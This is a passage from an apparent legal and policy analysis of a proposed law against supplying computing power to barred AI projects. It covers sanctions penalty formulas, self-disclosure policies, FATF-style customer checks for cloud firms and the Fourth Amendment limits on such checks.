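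Small intermediaries also have fewer assets to pay a fine and stronger incentives to take the risk. The 27 servers in Lui's alleged order cost about $281,000 each. In Liu's example, a Chinese buyer offered $400,000 for a server with eight H100s. If the servers were similar, the difference on one order would be:

27 × $400,000 − $7,600,000 = $3,200,000

An intermediary with two employees could hide or spend its money before investigators arrived, so prison may be the only serious penalty available. But the intermediary is not necessarily the most responsible party. A manufacturer that ignores obvious warning signs can make many times more from the same trade. A compute law should therefore require prosecutors to look for knowledge among a large supplier's managers before they settle with the company alone.

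Home countries can prosecute some people whom US prosecutors cannot reach, as France did in the Lafarge case. After Sun's plea, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Taiwan had indicted nine people in a separate case over Nvidia B300 chips.

### What a cutoff costs everyone else

ZTE had about 75,000 employees when BIS cut it off from US suppliers, and most had nothing to do with Iran. The order also hurt those suppliers. ZTE said it had bought more than $2.3 billion of goods from 211 US exporters in 2017. Acacia Communications, a Massachusetts maker of optical parts, had earned about 30 percent of its revenue from ZTE that year, and its share price fell by more than a third on the day BIS announced the order.

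Telephone companies in other countries also relied on ZTE to maintain their networks. BIS reduced the harm by giving ZTE a month's permission to support customers' existing equipment, but only in early July 2018, eleven weeks after the order. The harm to workers and customers also gave ZTE a political argument for relief, much as Halkbank benefited from Turkey's diplomatic importance. A severe penalty may deter less if suppliers expect the government to withdraw it.

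A denial order against a cloud firm would raise the same problem. Suppose the firm has 20,000 chips and rents 1,000 of them to the barred project. The other 19,000 may serve hospitals, banks and universities. Those chips could keep running under the order, but it would block replacements, repairs and controlled software updates. If 5 percent of the firm's chips failed each year, it would lose 1,000 in the first year, as many as it had rented to the project.

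The government could avoid some of this by requiring the firm to end the forbidden rental at once and barring it only from buying chips for expansion. That ban would still hurt a growing cloud firm quickly, but existing customers would keep their service. A full cutoff would make more sense for a firm that mainly served barred projects or kept supplying one after an order to stop. BIS could also publish the permission for repairs on the same day as the order, so that hospitals would not wait eleven weeks as ZTE's customers did.

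## How compliance programs and self-disclosure lower penalties

Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, but a supplier can often pay much less if it had a serious compliance program, reported its own violation or helped investigators. OFAC publishes its method for setting civil penalties, so a cloud firm can estimate how much each of these would reduce its penalty. The Justice Department and BIS have their own policies, and the agencies can disagree about the same self-disclosure.

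### OFAC's penalty calculation

OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, which form Appendix A to Part 501 of its regulations, work much like an algorithm:

1. OFAC decides whether the case deserves a penalty at all. It can instead take no action or send a cautionary letter.
2. It decides whether the case is "egregious".
3. It decides whether the company made a voluntary self-disclosure.
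4. Those two answers select one of four base penalties.
5. OFAC raises or lowers the base penalty for other factors, but never above the statutory maximum.

According to JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement*, OFAC gives substantial weight to four factors when deciding whether a case is egregious: willful or reckless conduct, awareness of the conduct, harm to the sanctions program, and the company's characteristics, such as its size and experience. Willfulness and awareness count most. A case would probably be egregious if a sales director told her staff not to ask about a reseller, but probably not if nobody noticed an email domain in an order file. OFAC might still expect a large cloud firm to have noticed the domain.

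OFAC treats a disclosure as voluntary only if the company makes it before, or at the same time as, any government agency discovers the violation or a very similar one. Replies to subpoenas and reports that are misleading or materially incomplete don't count. The company also loses the credit if a bank blocks or rejects a related payment and has to report it to OFAC, even if the company reported first. If a compute law copied this rule and also required lenders and landlords to report suspicious customers, their reports could deprive an honest cloud firm of its reduced penalty. The law should give credit to any firm that reports before it learns of an investigation.

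The table applies the four formulas described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased* to the running example. It uses the current caps and treats each of the six $1,440,000 invoices as a separate violation.

| | No voluntary disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Schedule amount: 6 × $377,700 = $2,266,200 | Half the transaction value, capped at $188,850: 6 × $188,850 = $1,133,100 |
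| Egregious | Statutory maximum: 6 × $2,880,000 = $17,280,000 | Half the statutory maximum: 6 × $1,440,000 = $8,640,000 |

Disclosure halves the base penalty in both rows, but a finding that the case is egregious multiplies it by more than seven. A cloud firm therefore gains more from keeping its staff honest and attentive than from disclosing a violation afterwards. In the top row, the caps reduce the penalty on one invoice from $720,000, half the invoice's value, to $188,850.

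The caps also make the penalty depend on how the firm bills. If the reseller had paid the whole $8.64 million at once, OFAC might count one violation, and the base penalties in the top row would fall to $377,700 and $188,850, while the bottom row would stay the same. A compute law could avoid this by basing penalties on the chip-hours supplied.

For small sales, the schedule is much gentler than the statutory maximum. OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) revised the schedule, which rises in steps with the size of the transaction. A self-service account costing $11,520 falls in the $25,000 step. If the barred project deceived the firm into opening 125 such accounts, the base penalty would be:

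125 × $25,000 = $3,125,000

That is about 7 percent of the $47.2 million maximum. With disclosure it would be half the price of the accounts, or $720,000.

After finding the base penalty, OFAC considers such things as the company's compliance program, its repairs after the violation, its cooperation and its record. A company that didn't disclose but cooperates substantially can generally expect a reduction of 25 to 40 percent, and a first violation can earn up to 25 percent. If the cloud firm's case was not egregious and it received the full reduction for cooperation, it would pay:

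$2,266,200 × 0.60 = $1,359,720

A firm that stays silent but cooperates if caught could pay only $226,620 more than the base penalty with disclosure, and so recover most of the discount. The difference may be larger because a firm that discloses can also earn extra credit for cooperating, but the guidelines set no percentage for that credit.

### Five parts of a compliance program

In May 2019 OFAC published a framework describing what it expects of a compliance program. OFAC had long avoided recommending any particular kind, although, as Morrison Foerster's *OFAC’s Framework for Sanctions Compliance and its Impact on Recent Enforcement Cases* points out, it had begun writing similar commitments into settlements the previous fall. The framework applies to companies in general. For a data center that rents out large clusters, its five parts might mean the following:

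- **Management commitment.** The head of compliance can stop a rental over the sales department's objection, and reports to the board.
- **Risk assessment.** The company ranks customers by how hard it is to identify the real user. A new reseller asking for 1,000 linked chips would rank near the top.
- **Internal controls.** Staff can't switch on a large cluster until somebody has recorded who will use it and compared that name, and the email addresses in the order, with the list of barred projects.
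- **Testing and auditing.** An auditor who doesn't work for the sales team picks several reseller accounts and compares the contracts with login records and support calls.
- **Training.** Support engineers learn what to report and to whom, because they may be the only employees who talk to the real user.

The framework also lists ten root causes of past violations, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *OFAC Issues Compliance Commitments Framework* (2019). They include poor checks on customers and compliance work scattered among offices that don't share information. A cloud firm could easily have the second problem if its engineers know who is using its computers but only its lawyers know who is barred.

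A good compliance program can reduce a penalty by helping persuade OFAC that a violation was an honest mistake, and it can earn further credit if it leads the company to fix the problem, according to the OFAC framework quoted in RegReport's *Treasury’s foreign sanctions unit publishes framework for compliance* (2019). OFAC doesn't promise a fixed discount for either.

### When the Justice Department declines to prosecute

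A company that earns a lower civil penalty from OFAC can still face criminal charges. The Justice Department's National Security Division, which prosecutes sanctions and export crimes, has traditionally been less lenient than the rest of the department toward companies that report themselves. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, attribute this to the division's view that such crimes are uniquely serious. The division's 2024 policy presumed that a company that disclosed, cooperated and fixed the problem would receive a non-prosecution agreement, a contract under which prosecutors bring no charges if the company meets certain conditions.

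A department-wide policy replaced it on March 10, 2026. The presumed result is now a declination, which is a decision not to charge the company (Abrams, 2026, *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*). The company still has to give up its gains, and prosecutors can refuse a declination if there are aggravating circumstances. Akin's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* (2026) advises reporting possible national-security crimes directly to the National Security Division, so a cloud firm that told only BIS might not qualify for a declination.

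The division had already declined to prosecute a few cases under its older policies, including one in 2024 involving MilliporeSigma, a supplier of laboratory chemicals. A MilliporeSigma salesperson had helped a buyer pass off orders as purchases for a university laboratory, and the products went to China. The company reported this a week after hiring outside lawyers, well before they had finished investigating. The buyer and the salesperson pleaded guilty. The case resembles the running example because the name on the account concealed the real customer.

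The division announced two more declinations in 2025. One went to a NASA contractor whose employee had violated export controls. Corporate Compliance Insights called this declination only the second under the division's policy. The other went to White Deer, a private-equity firm that had bought a Texas company, discovered its illegal sales to Iran, Venezuela and other countries, and reported them. The Texas company received a non-prosecution agreement, and its former chief executive pleaded guilty. A large cloud provider that buys a smaller one could similarly discover that the smaller company had rented computing power to a barred project. The buyer would have good reason to report the rentals because its own managers had not approved them.

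On June 17, the National Security Division issued its first declination under the 2026 policy to the German engineering company Bosch, over shipments to Huawei, according to Fox Rothschild's *DOJ's Corporate Enforcement Policy Is Tested and Shows Self-Disclosure Works* (2026). Mayer Brown's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination* (2026) notes that the exports included software as well as products.

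Extreme Networks, an American maker of network equipment, got a less favorable result in October 2026. Its Russian subsidiary had filled 11 orders for a weapons manufacturer whose parent company was under US sanctions. According to prosecutors, employees in Russia hid the customer's identity from the company's compliance group. Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ’s First “Near-Miss” NPA* (2026) explains that the Justice Department considered the company's disclosure late but treated it as a "near miss" because the company cooperated fully and fixed the problem. The department gave the company a non-prosecution agreement with a total criminal penalty of about $976,000, including forfeiture of its revenue from the sales. OFAC accepted the same disclosure as voluntary but found the case egregious.

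The forfeiture could matter more to a cloud firm than the rest of the penalty. If the firm in the running example had to give up all its revenue, it would lose $8.64 million. At the 30 percent margin assumed earlier, it would already have spent about $6 million providing the service and would not get that back.

### BIS's invitation to report old rentals

BIS also reduces penalties for voluntary disclosure, but since 2024 it has treated a "deliberate failure to disclose a significant apparent violation" as an aggravating factor. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Final Rule for Voluntary Self-Disclosure Procedures* explains that a company can no longer safely fix a serious violation and keep quiet about it. BIS also gives a company credit for information that leads to a penalty against someone else. A cloud firm could earn this credit by reporting a reseller that deceived it or a competitor that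 took over the customer.

This policy puts some data centers in a difficult position. BIS said in November 2026 that companies whose past deals fail the 50 percent test it reads into section 744.23 "should submit a voluntary self disclosure" (quoted by Holland & Knight). Suppose a Malaysian data center bought chips in 2024 for a Chinese company that would rent 60 percent of the center's capacity. The data center's lawyers had read BIS's advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had told it that the deal was legal.

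If the data center reports itself, it gives BIS evidence for a legal theory that the data center might defeat in court. It may also implicate the company that sold it the chips. The EAR generally forbid anyone to use or service an item they know was exported illegally, so a data center that accepts BIS's theory may need permission to keep its machines running. BIS's May 2026 allowance for operators that already have chips might help, but it arose from a different question.

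If the data center says nothing and a court later agrees with BIS, its silence could increase the penalty. BIS may also find out anyway. If the data center applies for a license to keep serving Chinese customers above the new limit, its application will reveal much about its existing business. The seller might also report the deal first to protect itself.

A data center with clear records of what it relied on should probably disclose the facts before it applies for a license, while denying that they amount to a violation. Disclosure still costs money and invites an investigation, and it is a poor choice for a company whose old emails show that it knew the rental was doubtful. Seagate's $300 million penalty shows that misreading a new rule can be expensive even without criminal charges.

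Companies might normally ask the agency informally what to do, but *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) describes a Commerce Department that is emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. BIS could resolve much of the dilemma by promising not to penalize a rental if the company can document that it relied on the old advice and reports the rental by a fixed date. BIS would lose some penalties, which it might have trouble defending in court anyway, but it would learn where many chips are.

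### Whether leniency leads companies to report

The declinations show that some companies come forward, but not whether they would have done so without the policy. Companies that keep quiet don't appear in the figures, and the 2026 policy is too new to judge.

Other fields offer better evidence on leniency. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that discoveries of US price-fixing cartels rose soon after the Justice Department introduced a stronger leniency program in 1993, then fell below their earlier level. This is the pattern to expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. However, each cartel member fears that another will confess first and receive immunity. In a chip rental, a reseller and a cloud firm are in a similar position only if both know about the barred project.

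Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) examined a program in which the Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report if the government had recently inspected them or taken action against them. The study also found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged reporting. Leniency therefore seems to work best when companies expect the government to catch them.

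OFAC's numbers suggest the same thing. In an egregious case, the cloud firm can disclose and face a base penalty of $8.64 million, or stay silent and risk $17.28 million. If it cares only about the fine, disclosure pays when the chance of getting caught exceeds 50 percent. At a 15 percent chance, silence has an expected cost of:

0.15 × $17,280,000 = $2,592,000

OFAC would have to discount penalties by more than 85 percent to make disclosure cheaper than staying silent. A discount that large would weaken the threat to firms that knowingly take the risk, so improving detection may be wiser. Criminal law gives companies another reason to disclose, because a decision not to prosecute (a declination) spares the company a conviction. But it doesn't protect guilty employees, so the people who know most about an illegal rental may have the strongest reason not to report it.

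### Programs that exist only on paper

A fair objection is that a rich company can get leniency by writing a long manual that nobody follows. Clifford Chance's *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019) predicted that OFAC's framework would become a "checklist" that the agency might apply mechanically, and a company can satisfy a checklist without changing how it sells.

Under the current rules, a compliance manual alone does not protect a company from an OFAC fine or from prosecution. Prosecutors' decision to decline charges depends on disclosure, cooperation and remediation. OFAC also considers whether the compliance program was adequate when the violation occurred, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Feds Again Encourage Self-Disclosure of Export Control and Sanctions Violations*. Extreme Networks had a compliance group, but OFAC still found its case egregious.

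The objection would apply more strongly to the complete defense suggested earlier for firms that carry out specified checks. A cloud firm could collect a signed form from every reseller, never read the forms, and claim the defense. Congress could make this harder by requiring the firm to prove that its program worked in practice, for example with records of the customers it rejected and the alarms its staff investigated. Congress should also deny the defense to a firm whose own employees knew the truth, even if its compliance department did not.

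### When the training run is already finished

Self-disclosure works well for violations that leave something to correct. A bank that finds a blocked customer's money can freeze it. If a barred project has already trained a model and copied it elsewhere, a report from the cloud firm can't reverse the training or the copying, but OFAC's formula gives the same 50 percent discount on the penalty as long as the firm reports before the government finds out.

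Waiting can even pay. At a 30 percent margin, the cloud firm earns $432,000 from each monthly invoice. If OFAC would treat the case as not egregious, each extra month before disclosure adds only $188,850 to the base penalty, which leaves the firm with:

$432,000 − $188,850 = $243,150

A firm that knowingly waited would risk having OFAC find its case egregious. With that finding, the base penalty would rise by $1,440,000 a month even if the firm disclosed, so the firm would lose money by waiting. But OFAC would have to find out when the firm learned the truth, and the firm controls most of the evidence.

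A compute law should tie the penalty discount to how soon a firm acts after discovering a barred user. It could give the full discount only to firms that suspend access immediately and report within, say, 72 hours, and reduce the discount each day after that. The reporting period should start when any responsible employee learns who the user is, because a firm could otherwise postpone the deadline by keeping the news from its lawyers.

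A report made after a run has ended can still identify the people behind the project, the reseller and the accounts that paid for the rental, and it may help investigators find copies of the model or stop the next run. If Congress gave no credit for late reports, a firm that discovered only after the run that it had supplied a barred project would have a strong incentive to delete its records. A modest penalty reduction, on condition that the firm preserves all the records it has, would keep some of that evidence available. The reduction shouldn't extend to a firm that knew about the run while it could still have stopped it.

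## Customer checks in every country, the FATF model

A cloud firm can stop and report a barred project only if it finds out who its customer is. If the law punishes only suppliers that know who the user is, a firm that never asks can often truthfully say it did not know. Willful blindness does not cover a firm whose order form merely lacks a space for the user's name. A supply crime therefore needs a duty to run know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service.

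If a firm has a duty to check its customers, its own file shows what it learned, and a missing file can be a violation regardless of what anyone knew. Banks already have this duty. TD Bank processed more than $400 million for a money-laundering network without promptly reporting the suspicious activity, and it paid about $3.1 billion in penalties, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026).

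Customer checks in one country would achieve little if a barred project could rent computing power in another country that didn't require them. Governments have had the same problem with money laundering since the 1980s, and they deal with it mainly through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets worldwide standards for banks and other financial firms.

### Treaties that require countries to create a crime

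FATF's standards are not binding, but two other instruments oblige countries to punish terrorist financing. The first is the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1999. Countries that join it must make it a crime to provide or collect funds, directly or indirectly, intending or knowing that someone will use them for terrorist acts. Prosecutors need not show that anyone spent the money on an attack. The convention also directs countries to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, but leaves most of the details to each country.

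A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and only four had joined the 1999 UN convention against terrorist financing by September 11, 2001. On September 28, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member. The resolution ordered every member to criminalize terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets and stop people in its territory from providing terrorists with funds or financial services. Countries had 90 days to report what they had done. The resolution did not define terrorism, which left governments free to apply it to opponents who were not terrorists.

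The Security Council could in principle order every country to forbid supplying computing power to barred AI projects. That would be much faster than collecting signatures on a treaty, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The resolution would also have to define a barred project, or governments could use it against a rival's ordinary laboratories.

### How FATF turns advice into law

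The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989. It cannot pass laws or fine anyone. It publishes 40 recommendations, governments agree to write them into their own law, and officials from other countries then review the results. According to FATF (2026), 205 countries and territories have made this commitment.

The table summarizes the recommendations that matter most for a supply crime. The compute versions are illustrations, since FATF has no standards for data centers.

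| Subject | What a bank must do | A version for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Verify who the customer is and understand what the account is for | Verify the renter and record the purpose before switching on a large cluster |
| Ownership | Identify the people who ultimately own or control the customer | Identify the people behind the renter, including a reseller's owners |
| Records | Keep the customer file and transaction records for at least five years | Keep contracts, payments, chip-hours and login records |
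| Suspicious activity | Report it promptly to a government unit without telling the customer | Report likely barred users to a government unit |
| Payment information | Send the payer's and recipient's details along with the money | Send the end user's name up the chain of resellers along with the order |

The last row matters most in the running example. Smaller foreign banks resemble resellers, because large banks make international payments for their customers. FATF expects the large bank to assess the smaller bank's controls, but under its 2016 guidance the large bank need not check each of the smaller bank's customers. A cloud firm following that rule would read the reseller's compliance manual but would not learn the barred project's name, and a reseller set up as a front could have an excellent manual. If the reseller had to name the user with the order, it would have to either reveal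 the project or lie in writing, and the lie would give prosecutors evidence.

Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that FATF's country reviews have two parts. For technical compliance, reviewers assess the law on paper and rate the country on each recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they assess what happens in practice and rate the country as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes. Canada's 2026 review included no non-compliant ratings, but its effectiveness was only moderate on five of the 11 outcomes. A compute agreement would need both kinds of review, because a country can write a good law and seldom enforce it.

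FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix their problems by agreed dates. The black list is for the most serious cases, and FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to those countries or, at worst, countermeasures. The grey list had 22 countries and territories in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* reports that FATF removed four in October and added none, leaving 18, and that Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remain on the black list.

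### Laws on paper and results in practice

FATF's reviews find that countries are much better at passing the required laws than at making them work. According to its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, countries had satisfactorily put 76 percent of its recommendations into law, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the 120 countries reviewed had only low or moderate effectiveness at getting private firms to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. About half the countries had the necessary laws on company ownership, and 9 percent had effective ones.

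A barred project would also most want to defeat the ownership check, because it can hide behind a new company. The United States is itself weak on this check. In a review published on December 1, 2026, FATF called the US system "mature and highly capable" but found "longstanding gaps" (Jarvis, 2026, *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*). According to ABC Color, the country did well on nine of the 11 practical outcomes and 30 of the 40 recommendations. However, the rules that implement its 2021 ownership law exempt companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. FATF gave the country three years to fix the main problems and placed it under closer monitoring. Until then, cloud firms and investigators who want to know who owns a new Delaware company can't rely on a complete federal register.

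Poor countries have much more trouble. FATF's president said in October that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That may matter less for compute, since few of these countries have the electricity for a large training cluster.

These ratings are limited as evidence because they measure how well institutions appear to work, not how much crime they prevent. Nobody has a reliable count of the laundering that would happen without FATF.

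### What happened when FATF added a new industry

Cryptocurrency firms, such as exchanges, are the nearest precedent for extending financial checks to data centers. FATF brought them under its standards in October 2018 and published the detailed requirements in June 2019. By April 2026, almost seven years later, reviewers had assessed 149 countries and territories against these requirements. One was fully compliant and 51 were largely compliant, together about 35 percent. Another 64 were partially compliant and 33 were non-compliant.

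FATF also surveyed governments about what they had done. Among the 130 that answered questions on licensing, 95 said they required cryptocurrency firms to have a license or registration, but only 76 had ever issued one. The gap was larger for the "travel rule", which makes these firms send the names of payer and recipient with each transfer. Of 109 governments, 91 had passed the rule, but 55 of those had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action focused on it:

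91 − 55 = 36 governments with both a law and some enforcement, or 33 percent of 109

The true share may be lower, because governments reported their own progress, nobody verified their answers, and 58 members of the network didn't respond.

Governments that banned cryptocurrency business did no better. In the survey, 33 said they prohibited some or all of it, and reviewers had rated only six of those largely compliant. FATF warns that a ban is hard to make effective unless authorities actively look for illegal firms. A government that forbids supplying computing power to barred AI projects would likewise have to look for illegal suppliers.

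Countries could probably put a compute agreement into effect faster than this. A cryptocurrency exchange is mostly software and can move to another country in days, whereas a data center needs a building, a power connection and thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers. The agreement could also begin with the few dozen countries that have large clusters, without waiting for all 205. But the checks are most likely to fail at resellers, which may own no machines and so resemble exchanges more than data centers.

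### Pressure from the lists and its cost to lawful customers

Grey-listing is meant to do enough economic harm that governments change their laws. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that when a country was grey-listed, its capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The countries FATF lists already have weak institutions, which could drive investors away even without a listing. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose control variables that would separate the effect of weak institutions from that of the listing, but such controls can't rule out every other cause of the fall.

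*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) found a smaller effect in data on actual payments from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. Listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The two results measure different things, but both suggest that listing is costly for the listed country.

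Most of that cost comes from private decisions. FATF does not require extra checks on every customer from a grey-listed country, as National Law Review points out, and US banks' legal duties come from US law. Banks and investors often avoid these countries anyway because they expect more work and risk.

Lawful customers can lose their bank accounts for the same reason. The World Bank (2015) surveyed banks and regulators about the accounts through which large banks serve smaller foreign ones. Three-quarters of the large international banks reported fewer of these accounts, and about half of the regulators reported a decline in their countries. The Charity & Security Network commissioned a survey of 305 US nonprofits working abroad, published in 2017. Two-thirds had trouble with their banks, mostly delayed transfers, higher fees and demands for unusual paperwork, though only about 6 percent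 had lost an account. Neither survey shows how much of the trouble came from FATF's standards, because banks also drop customers who earn them too little.

Cloud firms would face the same temptation with small customers. Suppose a full check, including ownership, costs $5,000. That is less than 0.1 percent of the $8.64 million rental. On the self-service account with eight chips, the firm earns $11,520 a month, and at a 30 percent margin its monthly profit is:

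$11,520 × 0.30 = $3,456

Checking a customer who stayed for one month would therefore cost the firm more than the customer brought in. The firm would probably refuse such customers from countries where checking is difficult, so a compute law should require full checks only for large rentals.

A compute agreement would need its own list of countries with weak controls, because FATF's June grey list did not include Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, where much of the offshore trade in AI chips takes place. The natural penalty for being listed would be tighter limits on new chips. That would worry a country with a growing data-center industry but do little to one that makes its own chips.

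### A 2023 plan for large training runs

The most detailed early plan for applying these ideas to compute came from Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in total computing operations, and revises it as training methods improve.
2. Providers count each customer's use from their billing records and begin checks before the customer reaches the threshold.
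3. They verify the customer and its owners, ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, look into anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
4. They keep watching for changes, such as a customer that said it would run finished models but seems to be training one.
5. They report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse those that the law forbids them to serve.

Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4, so that the scheme would affect only a handful of developers. They expected the number to grow as training runs did. A common estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The rental in the running example supplies about 6.2 × 10²⁴ on the earlier assumptions:

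(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6.2 × 10²⁴) = 3.2

The barred project could therefore rent three such clusters from three firms, and none of the firms would have to check it. But BIS's limit on capacity would cover even one of those clusters if the customer were Chinese and the chips were abroad. A threshold meant to identify the largest developers is too high for a ban on supplying particular projects, which may stay small on purpose.

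Egan and Heim compare splitting purchases among cloud firms to "structuring", in which people divide a cash deposit to stay below the $10,000 level at which US banks must report it. Their main remedy is for cloud firms to share information about customers who buy from several of them. Antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

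They also draw on the history of customer checks at banks. US regulators did not enforce the cash-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, which suggests that a compute regulator should expect more customers to split up their purchases to avoid reporting as soon as enforcement begins.

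### The 2024 proposal for American cloud firms

Commerce proposed a broader set of checks in January 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have applied to every foreign customer of a US cloud firm, however small, and even to free trials. Before opening an account, the firm would have had to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service;
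- the names of its owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address, a telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account.

The firm would then have had to verify the customer's identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it was genuine. It would also have needed written procedures for when to refuse, restrict or close the account if it could not form that belief.

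Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks on their own customers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, US cloud firms would have been responsible for their resellers' compliance and would have certified it to BIS every year. The US firms would also have reported when foreign customers trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

In the running example, the reseller would have had to identify the barred project, and the cloud firm would have had a strong reason to audit the reseller. But the proposal defined a customer as whoever signs the contract, so a shell company between the project and the reseller could still have hidden the user. The proposal also exempted any customer once a firm determined that the customer and all its owners were American, so it would not have covered a barred project in California.

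Another weakness was that firms could discard the records two years after an account closed or was last used. The government has ten years to bring a case under IEEPA, so the evidence could disappear eight years before the deadline. A compute law should make the two periods match.

The rule never took effect. The training reports were based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, as Lu notes. The customer checks were based on an order from Trump's first term, so Commerce could apparently still adopt them, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. Section 744.24 instead makes hardware sellers ask foreign data centers for the results of their customer checks, which encourages the data centers to do them.

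### Data centers compared with banks

Checks should be easier to supervise at data centers than at banks because there are fewer large providers. More than 4,000 US banks have federal deposit insurance, while Egan and Heim name five companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as examples of the providers with the most advanced computing. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022. A compute scheme limited to large rentals would cost far less, but the cost would rise quickly if the scheme covered every small reseller.

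A bank knows who sent each payment, who received it and how much it was, but a cloud firm often can't tell what a customer does with its chips. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips connected, since training and running a model tend to need different arrangements. That would help the firm spot a false description of the work, though it wouldn't identify the people doing it.

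Cloud firms have more time than banks to stop misuse. FATF's president said that in Thailand stolen money could leave the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims took an average of 20 hours to realize what had happened, according to The Tribune. A training run, by contrast, lasts weeks or months. If the cloud firm's checks uncovered the barred project on day 30 of the 180-day rental, the firm could still withhold five-sixths of the computing time.

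It is harder for a cloud firm than for a bank to act quickly without alerting the customer. A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a report, so that investigators can follow the money in secret. A cloud firm that shuts down a cluster reveals its suspicion at once, and a project with any warning may copy its model elsewhere. A compute law could let investigators ask the firm to delay the shutdown briefly, but only after it has blocked large downloads.

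### Privacy and the Fourth Amendment

In *United States v. Miller* (1976, not the 2020 Google case of the same name), the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in their account records, which belong to the bank. Lu thinks this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, may also let the government obtain figures on how much compute a customer used, but not the customer's encrypted files. Requiring names, payments and chip-hours, which are most of what customer checks need, would therefore be relatively safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge.

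Cloud firms have some protection for their own records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show guest registers to the police on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A compute law that let inspectors demand customer files on the spot would be open to the same challenge.

The harder problem, as in the Google case, is whether a firm that looks inside customers' work has become the government's agent. Some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and whether the firm meant to help the government, while others ask whether the government compelled the search. Firms have often avoided being treated as agents by pointing to their own reasons for searching. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for looking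 for child sexual abuse material was enough.

If cloud firms began inspecting customers' models only after Congress passed a compute law, a court would have good reason to think they were doing it for the government, even if the firms pointed to their terms of service, which forbid illegal uses.

The 2024 proposal covered models with certain dangerous capabilities, but Lu objects that it did not explain how anyone would determine what a model could do. Although the proposal did not require cloud firms to inspect customers' data, a firm might have had to do so to find out.

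Foreign projects have a weaker claim to privacy. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents. The government could argue that a Beijing laboratory's files in Malaysia have no more protection. But a firm that scanned every customer's files to find foreign customers would also search Americans' files, so it should identify its customers before anyone looks at their data.

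## Licenses and exemptions that keep lawful users supplied

A cloud firm may be able to lawfully serve a customer covered by a ban, because broad bans usually have exceptions. Some exceptions are written into the statute, and others depend on a license. A specific license lets a named applicant carry out a particular deal, while a general license is a published permission for anyone who meets its conditions.

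### Medicine, donations and information

The material-support statutes exempt only medicine and religious materials. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), the Second Circuit held that the exemption for medicine did not cover a doctor who had offered to treat wounded al Qaeda fighters. A court that reads the exemption so narrowly would be very unlikely to apply it to computing time for a clinic.

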